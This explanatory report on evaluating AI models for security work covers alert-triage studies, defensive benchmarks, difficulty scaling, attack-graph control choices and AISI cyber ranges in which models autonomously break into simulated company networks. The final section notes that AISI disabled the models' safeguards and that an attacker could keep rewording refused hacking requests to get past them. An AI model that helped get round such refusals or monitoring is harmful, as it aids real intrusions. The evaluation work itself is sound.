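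### When a search finds nothing

When the agent in SIR-Bench lacked evidence, it mostly raised false alarms. The models in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, a study from October 2026, tended instead to dismiss real attacks. In that study, a model received 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from an attack, and could search the surrounding records before deciding whether to escalate or dismiss each one.

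The researchers produced the alerts by replaying old logs through a working copy of the monitoring software, not by monitoring a live organisation, although the paper describes the records as "enterprise telemetry" and the monitoring system as live. The logs came from the Austrian Institute of Technology, which, according to *DeepChronos* (2026), collected eight synthetic data sets from imitation company networks in 2022. Each contains several days of harmless activity and one multi-stage attack. *Next-generation cyberattack detection with large language models* (2026) adds that the normal behaviour was generated and that the attack steps took place at known times.

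Researchers use such data because they need to know exactly which records belong to an attack, and a real company rarely knows this. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) found only one existing set of alerts that met its requirements, and it was built from the same Austrian logs. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) recorded 25 new scenarios in a laboratory because many existing data sets had too few attack events or imprecise labels. Controlled conditions make the labels exact, but they also remove much of the mess that an analyst would face in a real company.

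The October study compared five ways of organising the model's work:

- making up to three searches and then answering;
- searching one step at a time, with each result guiding the next search;
- running three step-by-step investigations and taking the majority verdict;
- reviewing and revising its own answer;
- writing and answering checking questions before revising its answer.

All five approaches used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, so their error rates are poor evidence about current models. The simplest approach did best but still missed 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the worst missed 70.2%. Self-review introduced more errors than it fixed. When the model revised its answers, it corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong. When it used checking questions, it corrected 25 and made 132 wrong.

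Across the five approaches, the model wrongly dismissed an attack 602 times. In 211 of those cases (35%), its searches had found no records. With the step-by-step approach, it dismissed 98.6% of attacks when it found no records and 30.3% when it found at least one.

The model dismissed 1,148 alerts after finding no records. Of these, 937 were harmless and 211, or 18%, were attacks. Attacks also made up 18% of the whole sample, so an alert that the model closed after an empty search was about as likely to be an attack as one picked at random. Closing alerts after an empty search often looks like a good policy because most alerts are harmless.

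Some attacks may have been harder to investigate, which could explain both the empty searches and the wrong verdicts. But all five approaches had access to the same records, and 199 of the 225 attack alerts were escalated by at least one of them. So in most cases the problem was probably what the model searched for, not a lack of evidence.

In a real organisation, a search can also come back empty because the log was never collected or a clock was wrong. The tools in this study searched for records around the time of the alert, so a clock that was an hour slow could have made a sensible search return nothing. The replayed data had consistent times and identified each machine correctly, so the study does not measure how often such empty results would mislead a model.

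### AIDA and its seven missed attacks

The researchers built a system called AIDA to stop models from treating an empty search as a reason to close an alert. It gives the same model three roles. The Strategist plans the searches. An ordinary program runs them and notes whether each one found records, found nothing or failed. After the Strategist proposes a verdict, the Adversary looks for contradictions and gaps in the evidence without seeing the Strategist's reasoning. The Judge then makes the final decision or orders more searches.

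The Judge may escalate an alert only with concrete evidence of malicious activity. It may dismiss one only with positive evidence of a harmless explanation or after a sufficiently complete search.

AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and wrongly escalated about 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones. It made about twice as many searches before dismissing an alert as before escalating one, whereas the five earlier approaches made roughly the same number before either decision.

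Most of the improvement in detection seems to come from how the Strategist searches. On 300 of the alerts, the Strategist alone caught 92.6% of attacks, the same share as the full system. The other two roles reduced false alarms from about five to one. AIDA had an advantage over the earlier approaches because the researchers had adjusted its instructions using 170 other alerts from the same simulated attack.

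The attack alerts came from four kinds of activity, and AIDA did very unevenly on them.

| Activity behind the alert | Attack alerts | Missed by AIDA |
|---|---|---|
| Searching a website for hidden folders | 126 | 2 |
| Scanning a website for weaknesses | 94 | 1 |
| Scanning for other services | 3 | 3 |
| Gaining administrator rights | 2 | 1 |

Four of the seven misses came after at least one empty search. Three involved a log entry that was identical, except for its time and a process number, to one from harmless activity. Nobody could classify such an entry from its text alone. An analyst might classify it by checking whether the user was an administrator or whether the company had planned maintenance, but the model had no access to account roles or change records.

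The simulated attack also stood out clearly from the harmless activity in the sample. Two rules about web server errors triggered 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A program that escalated only the alerts from those two rules would have missed five attack alerts and raised no false alarms, which is slightly better than AIDA. The comparison is unfair to AIDA, because nobody would know to write that program without first seeing the labels. On a real public website, broken links and faulty software can cause the same kinds of error every day without any attack.

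AIDA also did well on a second simulated attack, which had more varied stages and a smaller share of attack alerts. It caught 19 of the 20 attack alerts and wrongly escalated 2 of the 317 harmless ones. For the alert it missed, the Strategist searched for a web address that appeared only once, so the search returned only the original alert. This result makes it less likely that AIDA succeeded only because of the two web rules. But both attacks come from the same family of testbeds, so neither tests AIDA on a real company's logs.

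### How much evidence other tests keep

Some defensive tests begin with a question about an attack rather than with an alert that may be harmless. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) uses records from Alpine Ski House, a fictional company that Microsoft runs to demonstrate its security products. The records fill 57 tables and include eight simulated attacks. A model receives one alert and some related details, such as an account name, and must search the tables to answer a question about a later part of the attack.

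Wu and colleagues generated the 589 test questions from diagrams that link each alert to the accounts, machines and files it mentions. Each question takes its background from one alert and its answer from something linked to another. A model earns full marks for the right answer and partial credit for finding evidence along the way. Microsoft (2025) presents this as an improvement on multiple-choice tests, in which a model can guess.

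The model has to find its own evidence among many irrelevant records, as an analyst would. However, every question is about an attack that took place in the scenario, and every answer is in the tables. Wu and colleagues found that the company's security products had recorded each step of the attacks. So the model never has to decide that an alert is harmless, that a crucial log is missing or that the attacker did something nobody detected.

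In the 2026 conference version of *ExCyTIn-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest score, 0.606 out of 1. Anthropic has since released newer models, so the best models could probably score higher now.

Cisco's Sec-ACE, released in December 2026, covers attack, defence and software repair. In *Sec-ACE*, Yang and Karbasi (2026) explain that the model works in an isolated workspace, chooses its own tools and submits answers that a program marks against an answer key. In *GPT-6 пошла в атаку, Claude заняла оборону*, Antipov (2026) reports that the defensive part has 37 investigations with 325 questions, including some about Windows logs and phishing campaigns. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best defensive score at 76.6%. No model scored above 64.3% on questions about hunting for threats in Windows records.

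No model led every part of Sec-ACE. GPT-6 Cyber was the best attacker, but seven of the eight highest defensive scores belong to models with no results on the attacking tasks, mostly because their providers refused those tasks or do not offer them. An organisation choosing a model to investigate alerts should therefore not rely on its attacking score.

CyberSOCEval covers less of an investigation than ExCyTIn-Bench. It tests whether models can analyse malicious software and reason about threat reports. According to Verdict, a business news site, Microsoft has criticised the benchmark for not fully capturing work with live, noisy data. Microsoft helped to build ExCyTIn-Bench, so it has an interest in the comparison, but its criticism is reasonable if a company wants to know how a model will search its logs. CyberSOCEval can still be useful to a team whose analysts spend their time reading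 threat reports.

| Test | Where the evidence comes from | Whether the model searches for it | What the model must produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIR-Bench | Real incident patterns replayed in cloud accounts | Yes, in the account's logs | A verdict and supporting findings |
| The October 2026 alerts | Generated activity and attacks on a testbed | Yes, through monitoring software | A decision to escalate or dismiss |
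| ExCyTIn-Bench | Simulated attacks on a demonstration company | Yes, in 57 tables | An answer about a known attack |
| Sec-ACE, defensive part | Prepared investigations | Yes, in an isolated workspace | Answers to set questions |
| CyberSOCEval | Malicious software and threat reports | Little or not at all | Answers about the material |

Even a question can be a large hint. Asking a model which account an intruder used after entering the network reveals that there was an intruder and that an account is worth looking for. In *Cyber Defense Benchmark*, Chona, Kozlov and Kumar (2026) had models hunt for malicious events without such guidance. The best model in April 2026 flagged only 3.8% of them, although models were scoring well on tests with prepared questions. Newer models may do much better, and the tests differ in other ways. But the gap is large enough that a good score on prepared questions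 should not reassure a company that wants a model to hunt for attacks unprompted.

The amount of material to search matters as well. *DiagChain* (2026) reviews earlier tests and reports that success depends on how many steps separate the starting point from the answer, how much data the model must search and how many searches it can make. Wu and colleagues prepared both short extracts around each attack and a continuous record covering 44 days. The short extracts are easier partly because somebody has already worked out when the attack took place.

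### Which omissions make a test too easy or too hard

Complete logs, correct clocks and clear evidence for every harmless case make a test easier than real work. So does choosing attacks that triggered alerts at every stage. A model that does well under these conditions may do much worse when part of the record is missing, and it is hard to predict which way it will err. The agent in SIR-Bench tended to raise false alarms, while GPT-4.1 tended to close alerts.

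Other omissions make a test too hard. Real analysts can often look up an employee's job, read a record of planned maintenance or ask a colleague. They may remember that the same backup program triggered this alert last Tuesday and was harmless. Without this information, a model may escalate a harmless alert that it could have dismissed in a company with good records. Begimher and colleagues note that logs from inside virtual machines would help their agent with malicious files, and some companies already collect them.

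These effects do not necessarily cancel out. Suppose a model detects 95 of 100 attacks and dismisses 75 of 100 harmless alerts in a test with complete logs but no maintenance records. A company then uses it on a similar mix of alerts, but a fifth of the attacks involve machines without logs, and the model detects only half of those. The model therefore misses more attacks than it did in the test, but the company's good maintenance records let it dismiss 15 more of the harmless alerts.

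| | In the test | In the company |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected, out of 100 | 95 | 86 |
| Harmless alerts dismissed, out of 100 | 75 | 90 |
| Correct decisions, out of 200 | 170 | 176 |

The model is right more often in the company than in the test, but it misses 14 attacks in the company, compared with 5 in the test. The test was therefore much too easy as a measure of how well the model catches attacks, though it would seem slightly too hard to anyone who looked only at overall accuracy.

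A company can reduce this problem by comparing the evidence in a test with its own. If it has no logs from inside its virtual machines, it should give little weight to results that depend on them. It can also run the same cases twice, once with complete records and once with its own known gaps, to see whether the model detects that records are missing. Neither SIR-Bench nor the October study describes any cases with wrong clocks or outdated lists of machines, so their results provide little evidence of how a model would handle either.

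Listing for the model which machines send logs and how far back those logs go would also help. Without that information, the model has no way to distinguish an empty search where nothing happened from one where the activity wasn't logged. Analysts who have worked at a company for years often know where its records are unreliable, but a model that starts each investigation afresh has this information only if someone has written it down.

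## Making scenarios harder in measured steps

A single score describes a model's performance at one level of difficulty. If a model judges 90% of alerts correctly in a test, a company still doesn't know how well the model would do with ten times as many machines or half as many logs. Evaluators can find out through difficulty scaling, which means making the same scenarios harder in steps, recording where performance falls, and then working out where an organisation's real cases lie on the same scale.

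### Changing one thing at a time

Evaluators need to know what made a scenario harder, so they choose one dimension and keep everything else the same.

| Dimension | How to make the scenario harder | Possible steps |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Hide the same attack among more machines | 10, 100, 1,000 machines |
| Length of the evidence chain | Require more linked records to reach the verdict | 2, 4, 6 records |
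| Noise | Add harmless records that resemble the attack | 10, 100, 1,000 records |
| Missing data | Delete a larger share of the records | 0%, 20%, 40% |
| Conflicting evidence | Add records that suggest the wrong verdict | 0, 1, 3 records |
| Time pressure | Allow less time or computing | 90, 60, 30 minutes |

Evaluators can easily change two dimensions at once by accident. Extra noise gives a model more to read, and evaluators usually limit how many tokens (words or parts of words) it can process. Adding noise without raising that limit also increases the time pressure. *CT0* (2026) argues that if nobody reports the computing budget, a score on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, measures the budget as much as the model. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, performance may also seem to level off only because the model ran out of time or permitted steps.

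*CyberGym-E2E* (2026), which tests how well models find and repair software weaknesses, separately varied the time limit (30 to 90 minutes) and the budget ($1 to $10) for each task. Each increase helped less than the one before. Claude Opus 4.5 did poorly on small budgets because its tokens were expensive, but it could achieve the best results with enough money. A company that plans to spend $1 per case should therefore not choose a model based on results at $10.

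Once evaluators have measured how performance falls as scenarios get harder, an organisation can compare the test with its own work. Suppose a model reaches the right verdict in 95% of cases that need two linked records, 90% of those that need four and 85% of those that need six. A company reviews last year's investigations and finds that the test covers most of them, which needed three to five records, but not its most serious incident, which needed 12.

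Test results are weak evidence about cases harder than any in the test. The model lost 2.5 percentage points for each extra record, so a straight line predicts 70% at 12 records, but there is little reason to trust that prediction. If the search software allows ten searches per case and each record takes one search, the model cannot gather all the evidence for a case that needs 12 records. The results for up to six records would be the same with or without that limit.

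Real cases can also be hard in several ways at once. If each record has a 95% chance of surviving, the full evidence is available in about 90% of cases that need two records but only 54% of those that need 12. A system could do well in one test that uses long chains with complete logs and in another that deletes records from short chains, but neither test would show how it handles long chains with missing records.

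The company's own count also has a gap, because it can include only the records in completed investigations. The hardest cases may be the ones that analysts closed by mistake or never solved, and their length is unknown.

### A scale built from successes and failures

Counting records does not help to compare a long, tidy case with a short, confusing one. Item response models, which come from educational testing, instead estimate difficulty from who succeeds at what. The simplest version gives each model one number for ability and each task one number for difficulty. The probability of success is

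P = 1 / (1 + exp(-(ability - difficulty))).

A model's chance of succeeding at a task depends only on the difference between the model's ability and the task's difficulty. A model with an ability of 2 has a 73% chance at a difficulty of 1, a 50% chance at 2, and a 12% chance at 4. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit a table of successes and failures, so nobody has to decide in advance what makes a task hard.

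*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) fitted this formula to the results of 11 AI agents (models with software that lets them use tools) on 250 tasks. Each task used real software to which the researchers had added new security weaknesses. The agent had four attempts to find and repair them without knowing their type, location or number.

The agents fell into three tiers. The first column of figures below gives their published chances of success on a task of median difficulty. The other two columns follow from the formula.

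| Tier | Median task | One unit harder | Two units harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top four agents | 77% | 55% | 31% |
| Middle two | 61% | 37% | 17% |
| Lower five | 42% | 21% | 9% |

The difficulty of 66 tasks was above the ability of the strongest agent, so it had less than an even chance of success on each attempt. For 20 of the tasks, all 44 attempts failed. A task that was slightly too hard would give the same result as one that was far too hard, so the data set a lower limit on the difficulty of these 20 tasks but no upper limit.

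The formula also assumes that an agent with greater ability has a better chance on every task, which is doubtful for security work. In CWE-bench, different agents led on different classes of weakness, although the top four were so close overall that chance may explain some of these differences. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluation, warns that "ability" in these models is a number defined by the formula rather than a measured success rate. It also describes versions with several abilities, which an organisation could use if it suspected that reading logs and judging suppliers were separate skills.

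Item response models can reduce the number of tasks needed to test an agent. *SecProbe* (2026), which tests coding agents on security weaknesses, uses an agent's earlier results to choose its next task, much as some computerised exams do. It needed 140 tasks to estimate agents' abilities to a set accuracy, compared with 181 when it chose tasks at random.

Placing a real case on the scale is harder, because an evaluator can't count successes on a case whose answer nobody knows. The evaluator could instead predict the case's difficulty from its features. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) first calculates the difficulty of tasks that agents have already attempted, then uses those values to train a predictor for new ones. A security team could try the same with features such as the number of machines and the share of missing logs. But if every test had correct clocks, the predictor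 could not learn how much harder a wrong clock makes a case, and the same limit applies to any other feature absent from the tests.

### A scale in hours of skilled work

Another way to measure difficulty is to time skilled people doing the task. METR, a research non-profit, introduced this approach for AI models in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Its researchers estimated how long 170 software tasks take a skilled person, then calculated each of 12 models' "50% time horizon", the task length at which the model succeeds 50% of the time. Measuring difficulty in time suits organisations because a manager can often say how long a piece of work takes but not its difficulty in an item response model.

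*Agent psychometrics* (2026) cites a finding that difficulty in item response models rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take, so each doubling of that time adds about the same amount of difficulty. Suppose a doubling adds 0.6 units and a model has a 50% horizon of ten hours. For an 80% chance of success, the model's ability must exceed the difficulty by about 1.4 units, which corresponds to tasks that take humans about a fifth as long. Its 80% horizon is therefore about two hours, so a horizon means little without its success rate.

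*Extending Cyber Task Horizons* (Peters, 2025) describes an early attempt to apply METR's method to hacking. In June 2025, the best models had a 50% horizon of six minutes, and horizons were doubling about every five months. In 2026, Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, ran a study with ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the leading models in that study had a 50% horizon of about three hours and that horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024.

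The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has the most detailed estimates. In its narrow cyber tasks, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) measures task length by how long experts took on over a third of the tasks and by experts' estimates for the rest. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

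In November 2025, AISI estimated that horizons were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. The next two leading models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above that faster trend.

These figures depend heavily on the token limit. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* put the horizon of the leading models at about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. The horizon's estimated doubling time also depends on the limit. The Decoder's article on AISI's analysis gives 67 to 91 days at the smaller limit and 40 to 50 days at the larger one. Developers have released stronger models since July, so current horizons are probably longer.

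Longer tasks also need more tokens. AISI found that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute and millions for one that takes an hour. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and a model may fail them for lack of tokens rather than lack of skill. Models solved about 8% of AISI's narrow tasks only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens.

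The longest horizons are the least certain. In May, AISI's longest task took an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with the smaller budget. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, a 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation beyond the longest task in the test. When a model solves every task, the data give a lower limit for its ability but no upper limit.

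Human completion times for long tasks are also uncertain. AISI has few measured times for its six longest tasks. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 5 of the 31 software tasks of eight hours or more had measured times, and the rest relied on estimates.

Human time is also an imperfect measure of how hard a task is for a model. AISI reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set. A longer horizon therefore doesn't guarantee better results on every kind of task within it.

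A coarser scale uses experience instead of hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* sorts 70 narrow tasks into four levels. Eighteen suit a technical person with little security experience, 25 need roughly one to three years of it, 19 need three to ten, and 8 need more than ten. A manager could classify an organisation's cases the same way by asking which staff normally handle them. However, the top level has only eight tasks, so a model's score there could change a lot if AISI replaced two or three of them.

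The security horizons all come from attacking tasks, so, like scores from cyber ranges, they are mainly evidence about the threat from AI attackers. The same is true of the single scale that Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* built from about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which measure how well AI can build exploits (tools or methods that take advantage of a weakness).

Risk assessment will probably follow a different pattern. AISI found that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit, and helps little when feedback is weak or absent. A model that rates a supplier 3 out of 10 cannot run a test to check whether the rating is right.

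Time is also harder to interpret in risk assessment. An analyst may need two days to close an alert because the manager who approved the work is on holiday, even though reading the records takes ten minutes. A company that wants to place its cases on a time scale should count only the hours analysts spend working and record separately which cases depended on asking someone.

### Choosing controls on seven attack graphs

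Attack graphs suit difficulty scaling because researchers can add points, routes or controls and still calculate the best answer. A small example shows why the problem becomes hard. An attacker can reach a database by a direct route with one step or an indirect route with two. Without controls, every step succeeds. Control A cuts the attacker's chance of success on the direct step to 0.1. Control B cuts it to 0.4 on the first indirect step. Control C cuts it to 0.5 on both the direct step and the second indirect step.

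The attacker takes the best remaining route, so the risk is the larger of the two chances.

| Controls | Direct route | Indirect route | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A and B | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| A and C | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B and C | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

A company that can afford only one control should buy C. If it can afford two, it should buy A and B, so the best pair leaves out the best single control. A company that buys C first will stay at 0.5 whether it adds A or B. This example has only three possible pairs, but the largest graph that Malacaria and Zhang built has 17 controls, and there are 24,310 ways to choose eight of them.

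Malacaria and Zhang asked versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to choose controls for their seven graphs at three or four budget levels. The models received a rating of high, medium or low for each control's effectiveness, and a second rating for how certain that was. A program calculated the best plan from the ratings' numerical values, which were hidden from the models. The models' plans were close to the optimum on the four simpler graphs but clearly short of it on the other three.

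The researchers then had four models from the same families rate eight unnamed plans for each graph and budget. The plans were the optimum, the four models' own choices, two produced by simple rules and one deliberately poor plan. One rule was to buy the most effective controls first, and the other was to buy the controls that applied to the most steps. The evaluators gave each plan one of six labels, from "very bad" (1) to "excellent" (6).

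On average, the optimal plan scored 4.82, the models' plans 4.29 to 4.63, the two simple rules 3.55 and 3.91, and the poor plan 1.76, so the evaluators could tell good plans from very bad ones. To see how this ability varied between graphs, Malacaria and Zhang calculated the rank correlation between each plan's rating and its formal risk. Perfect agreement would give -1, because lower-risk plans should get higher ratings.

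| Attack | Points | Routes | Controls | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial system, simple version | 6 | 2 | 5 | -0.867 |
| Ransomware | 7 | 2 | 37 | -0.581 |
| Software supplier | 14 | 1 | 13 | -0.558 |
| Industrial system, extended version | 15 | 12 | 16 | -0.731 |
| Cloud accounts | 15 | 6 | 11 | -0.355 |
| Shop payment systems | 20 | 12 | 13 | -0.315 |
| Container platform | 30 | 44 | 17 | -0.266 |

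Agreement was strongest on the smallest graph and weakest on the largest, and Malacaria and Zhang conclude that the models become more fragile as graphs grow more complex. But the graphs also differ in their routes, controls and subject, so the study does not isolate the effect of size. Of the two graphs with 15 points, the evaluators did much better on the one with more routes and controls. The two versions of the industrial attack come closest to a fair comparison. The extended version has more than twice as many points and six times as many routes, but the correlation weakened only from -0.867 to -0.731.

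Chance could easily explain the small differences at the bottom of the table, such as the one between -0.355 and -0.266, because each graph had only eight plans at each of three or four budget levels, or 24 to 32 in total. Chance probably doesn't explain the difference between either of those values and -0.867.

Even a perfect evaluator might not reach a correlation of -1, because Malacaria and Zhang calculated it across plans from all budget levels. In the example with three controls, C alone leaves a risk of 0.5 and is the best choice for a company that can afford one control. B and C together also leave a risk of 0.5, but a company that can afford two controls has a better option. The instructions told evaluators to judge each plan against others with the same budget, so an evaluator who followed them would rate C higher even though the risk is identical. This may have weakened the correlation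 more on some graphs than on others.

The ratings of Claude's plans also suggest that the evaluators found the complex graphs harder. Of the four models' plans, Claude's were the closest to the optimum but received the lowest ratings. Their rank by rating almost matched their rank by risk on the four simpler graphs, but was about two places too low on the other three. Malacaria and Zhang found that Claude had often chosen controls that had weak ratings but worked well together.

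The hidden numbers help explain this. A control with medium effectiveness and high certainty cuts the attacker's chance to 0.4, so two on the same route cut it to 0.16. One control with high effectiveness and medium certainty cuts it only to 0.2. An evaluator that looks for the word "high" will prefer the worse plan. But the evaluators never saw the numbers, and one that assumed a medium control cuts the chance to 0.5 would calculate 0.25 for the pair and reasonably prefer the single control. Some of the disagreement may therefore be about what the words mean, and that part would grow on routes with more controls.

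A better test of size would start with one graph and add routes one at a time, keeping the controls and wording the same and the numbers visible. If agreement still fell, the extra routes would be the likely cause.

### The effects of wording and labels

Wording needs to stay fixed because it can change ratings as much as a real difference in quality does. Malacaria and Zhang repeated the ratings with an instruction that asked about each plan's strengths and weaknesses but did not mention reducing risk. In a third version, they also replaced the six labels with numerical scores. Under both new instructions, the true optimum fell to second place, behind Gemini's plan.

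They also tested the deliberately poor plan under the name "optimal defender". The table compares its scores with those of the true optimum, which was rated under a neutral name in a separate round.

| Instruction | True optimum | Poor plan, neutral name | Poor plan called "optimal" | How often the mislabelled plan scored higher than the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the remaining risk, choose a label | 4.82 | 1.76 | 3.44 | 26% |
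| Judge strengths and weaknesses, choose a label | 4.59 | 2.17 | 4.40 | 43% |
| Judge strengths and weaknesses, give a number | 4.74 | 3.32 | 5.30 | 71% |

Under the first instruction, the name raised the poor plan's score by 1.68 points, more than the 1.27-point gap between the optimum and the plan that simply bought the most effective controls. Calling the true optimum a poor strategy had a smaller effect, lowering its score by an average of 0.44 points. The evaluators showed no overall preference for plans that carried their own model's name.

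Newer models may be harder to sway, but the result matters for real assessments because business documents often contain such labels. A supplier may call its most expensive package "recommended", and a consultant may describe a plan as "best practice". A company can check its own model by rerunning the assessment without these words and seeing whether the answer changes. Asking the model directly about the remaining risk should also help, since the label had its smallest effect under that instruction.

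Disagreement with the computed optimum can be justified. When evaluators gave numerical scores for the shop payment graph, they all preferred Gemini's plan, which included end-to-end encryption of card data. That control was not the best choice for the routes in the graph, but it is widely recognised as strong protection for real shops. The evaluators may have ignored the problem as stated, or they may have used sound knowledge that the graph left out. A company would want a model to follow the graph if the graph describes its network accurately, and to object if it doesn't.

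### Taking information away

Malacaria and Zhang also removed information from the same graphs in steps, which isolates one dimension better than comparing seven different graphs. First, they replaced the controls' names with numbers so a model could no longer recognise a familiar product. The ratings hardly changed, and the optimum still scored 4.77, so the evaluators were not relying mainly on well-known names.

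Then the researchers removed the graph as well. The plan that bought the most effective controls rose from 3.77 to 5.42, and the optimum fell to 4.31. Choosing the controls with the best ratings was a sensible guess, because nobody could calculate the risk without the routes. When evaluators remove data, they should compare a model's answer with the best answer possible from the remaining data, as well as with the answer from the full data.

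In another experiment, Malacaria and Zhang asked models to reconstruct the graphs from partial information. They always gave the models the number of points and links. The reconstructions scored 7.57 out of 10 for overall similarity to the original when the models had a full description of the attack, and 6.03 when they had only the names of the controls. The realism of the attacks they described fell much less, from 9.11 to 8.54. The same four models did the scoring, so the exact figures should be treated with caution. The pattern is still worrying for an organisation with incomplete records, because a model may fill the gaps with a believable attack on a network the organisation doesn't have.

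The effect of size also depends on how a model is allowed to work. Malacaria and Zhang asked the chat versions of the four models to write programs to find the best controls. They ran the programs on 36 randomly generated graphs with up to 90 points, three times as many as in the largest of the original seven. Every run that finished found the optimum. With a limit of 25 minutes per graph, Claude's and Grok's programs finished on all 36, while ChatGPT's ran out of time on one and Gemini's on seven.

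A company that knows its routes and the strength of its controls should therefore use a program, written by a person or a model, to do the calculation. Most companies would first have to estimate the routes and control strengths, and the seven graphs do not test how well a model would estimate them for a real network.

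## Simulated attacks on whole networks

Even a company that has mapped its network well must estimate how capable its attackers are. An attack graph needs an estimate of the attacker's chance of success at each step, and those chances rise if criminals can run an AI model overnight for a few hundred dollars. Most organisations can't measure this themselves, so they rely on tests in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model plays the attacker.

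### How a range works

The designers of a range connect virtual machines the way a company connects its computers, and add accounts, files, business software and sometimes security products. Ghanem explained in 2025 that AISI's ranges include several operating systems, realistic network layouts and defensive tools. The designers also choose where the attacker starts and what it must reach. The model receives a goal, some standard software and a limit on time or tokens, and works without human help. Afterwards, the evaluators reset every machine so the next attempt starts from the same point.

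Percentages from different ranges are hard to compare because designers count different things. Some plan an attack in advance and count how many of its steps the model completes. Others hide short codes, called flags, on the machines and count how many the model finds, or count the machines it takes over. The strictest score is whether the model reached the final goal. Suppose the goal is a customer database on one of ten machines, and the model takes over only the other nine. It scores 90% if the designers count machines and zero if they count only reaching the goal.

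Scores for whole attacks can also rise suddenly. If a model has a 95% chance of succeeding at each of 32 steps and can't retry, it completes the attack in about 19% of runs. At 99% per step, it completes the attack in about 72%. Real models can retry, so the exact figures don't apply to them, but a modest gain in reliability can still turn a model that rarely finishes an attack into one that usually does.

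### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, would take an expert roughly 20 hours. AISI planted a route through the network for the model to find. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a newer version of the model later completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, a difference of three could easily be due to chance. The newer Mythos version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a range that imitates an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts.

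AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the company network in The Last Ones as small and weakly defended. Its planted route also guarantees that an attack is possible, which nobody can guarantee about a real network. AISI therefore spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and reported the first results on 1 December 2026.

Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Citing AISI's technical report, Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, says that the security company SpecterOps helped build Zero Energy and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. The network has separate corporate, management and research parts. Its protections include a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and security software on individual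 machines. The model starts without login details for the company's network and must gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part. The aim was to find out whether a model could discover an attack path that nobody had planted (AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

AISI tested three OpenAI models.

| Model | Runs in which it reached the goal | Median time | Median cost |
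|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) leads with a time of 5 hours 18 minutes and a cost of $50, but those figures are from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. Its median run took almost three times as long and cost more than three times as much. An organisation estimating what a typical attempt would cost an attacker should use the medians.

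The 12 successes are strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably defeat this range. A model with a 78% chance of success on each run would succeed 12 times in a row only about 5% of the time. But all 12 runs took place on one network, so we can't infer from them what share of companies the model could break into. One run on each of ten more networks would help us estimate that share much more than another hundred runs on Zero Energy.

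GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are weaker evidence, because AISI notes that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. The improvement since OpenAI released it in July is still large. AISI also reports that both Astra models formed and tested hypotheses about the network and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges. This matters to companies that have already fixed their well-known weaknesses, because a model that can only reuse published methods is much less of a threat to them.

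### How the test conditions affect the estimate

AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards, which normally make them refuse or limit help with hacking. The results therefore overstate what a criminal could do with the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra, though it is difficult to work out by how much. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for prohibited help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker could keep rewording a refused request, but GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, so the attacker would have to keep getting answers for hours without OpenAI's monitoring systems detecting the misuse.

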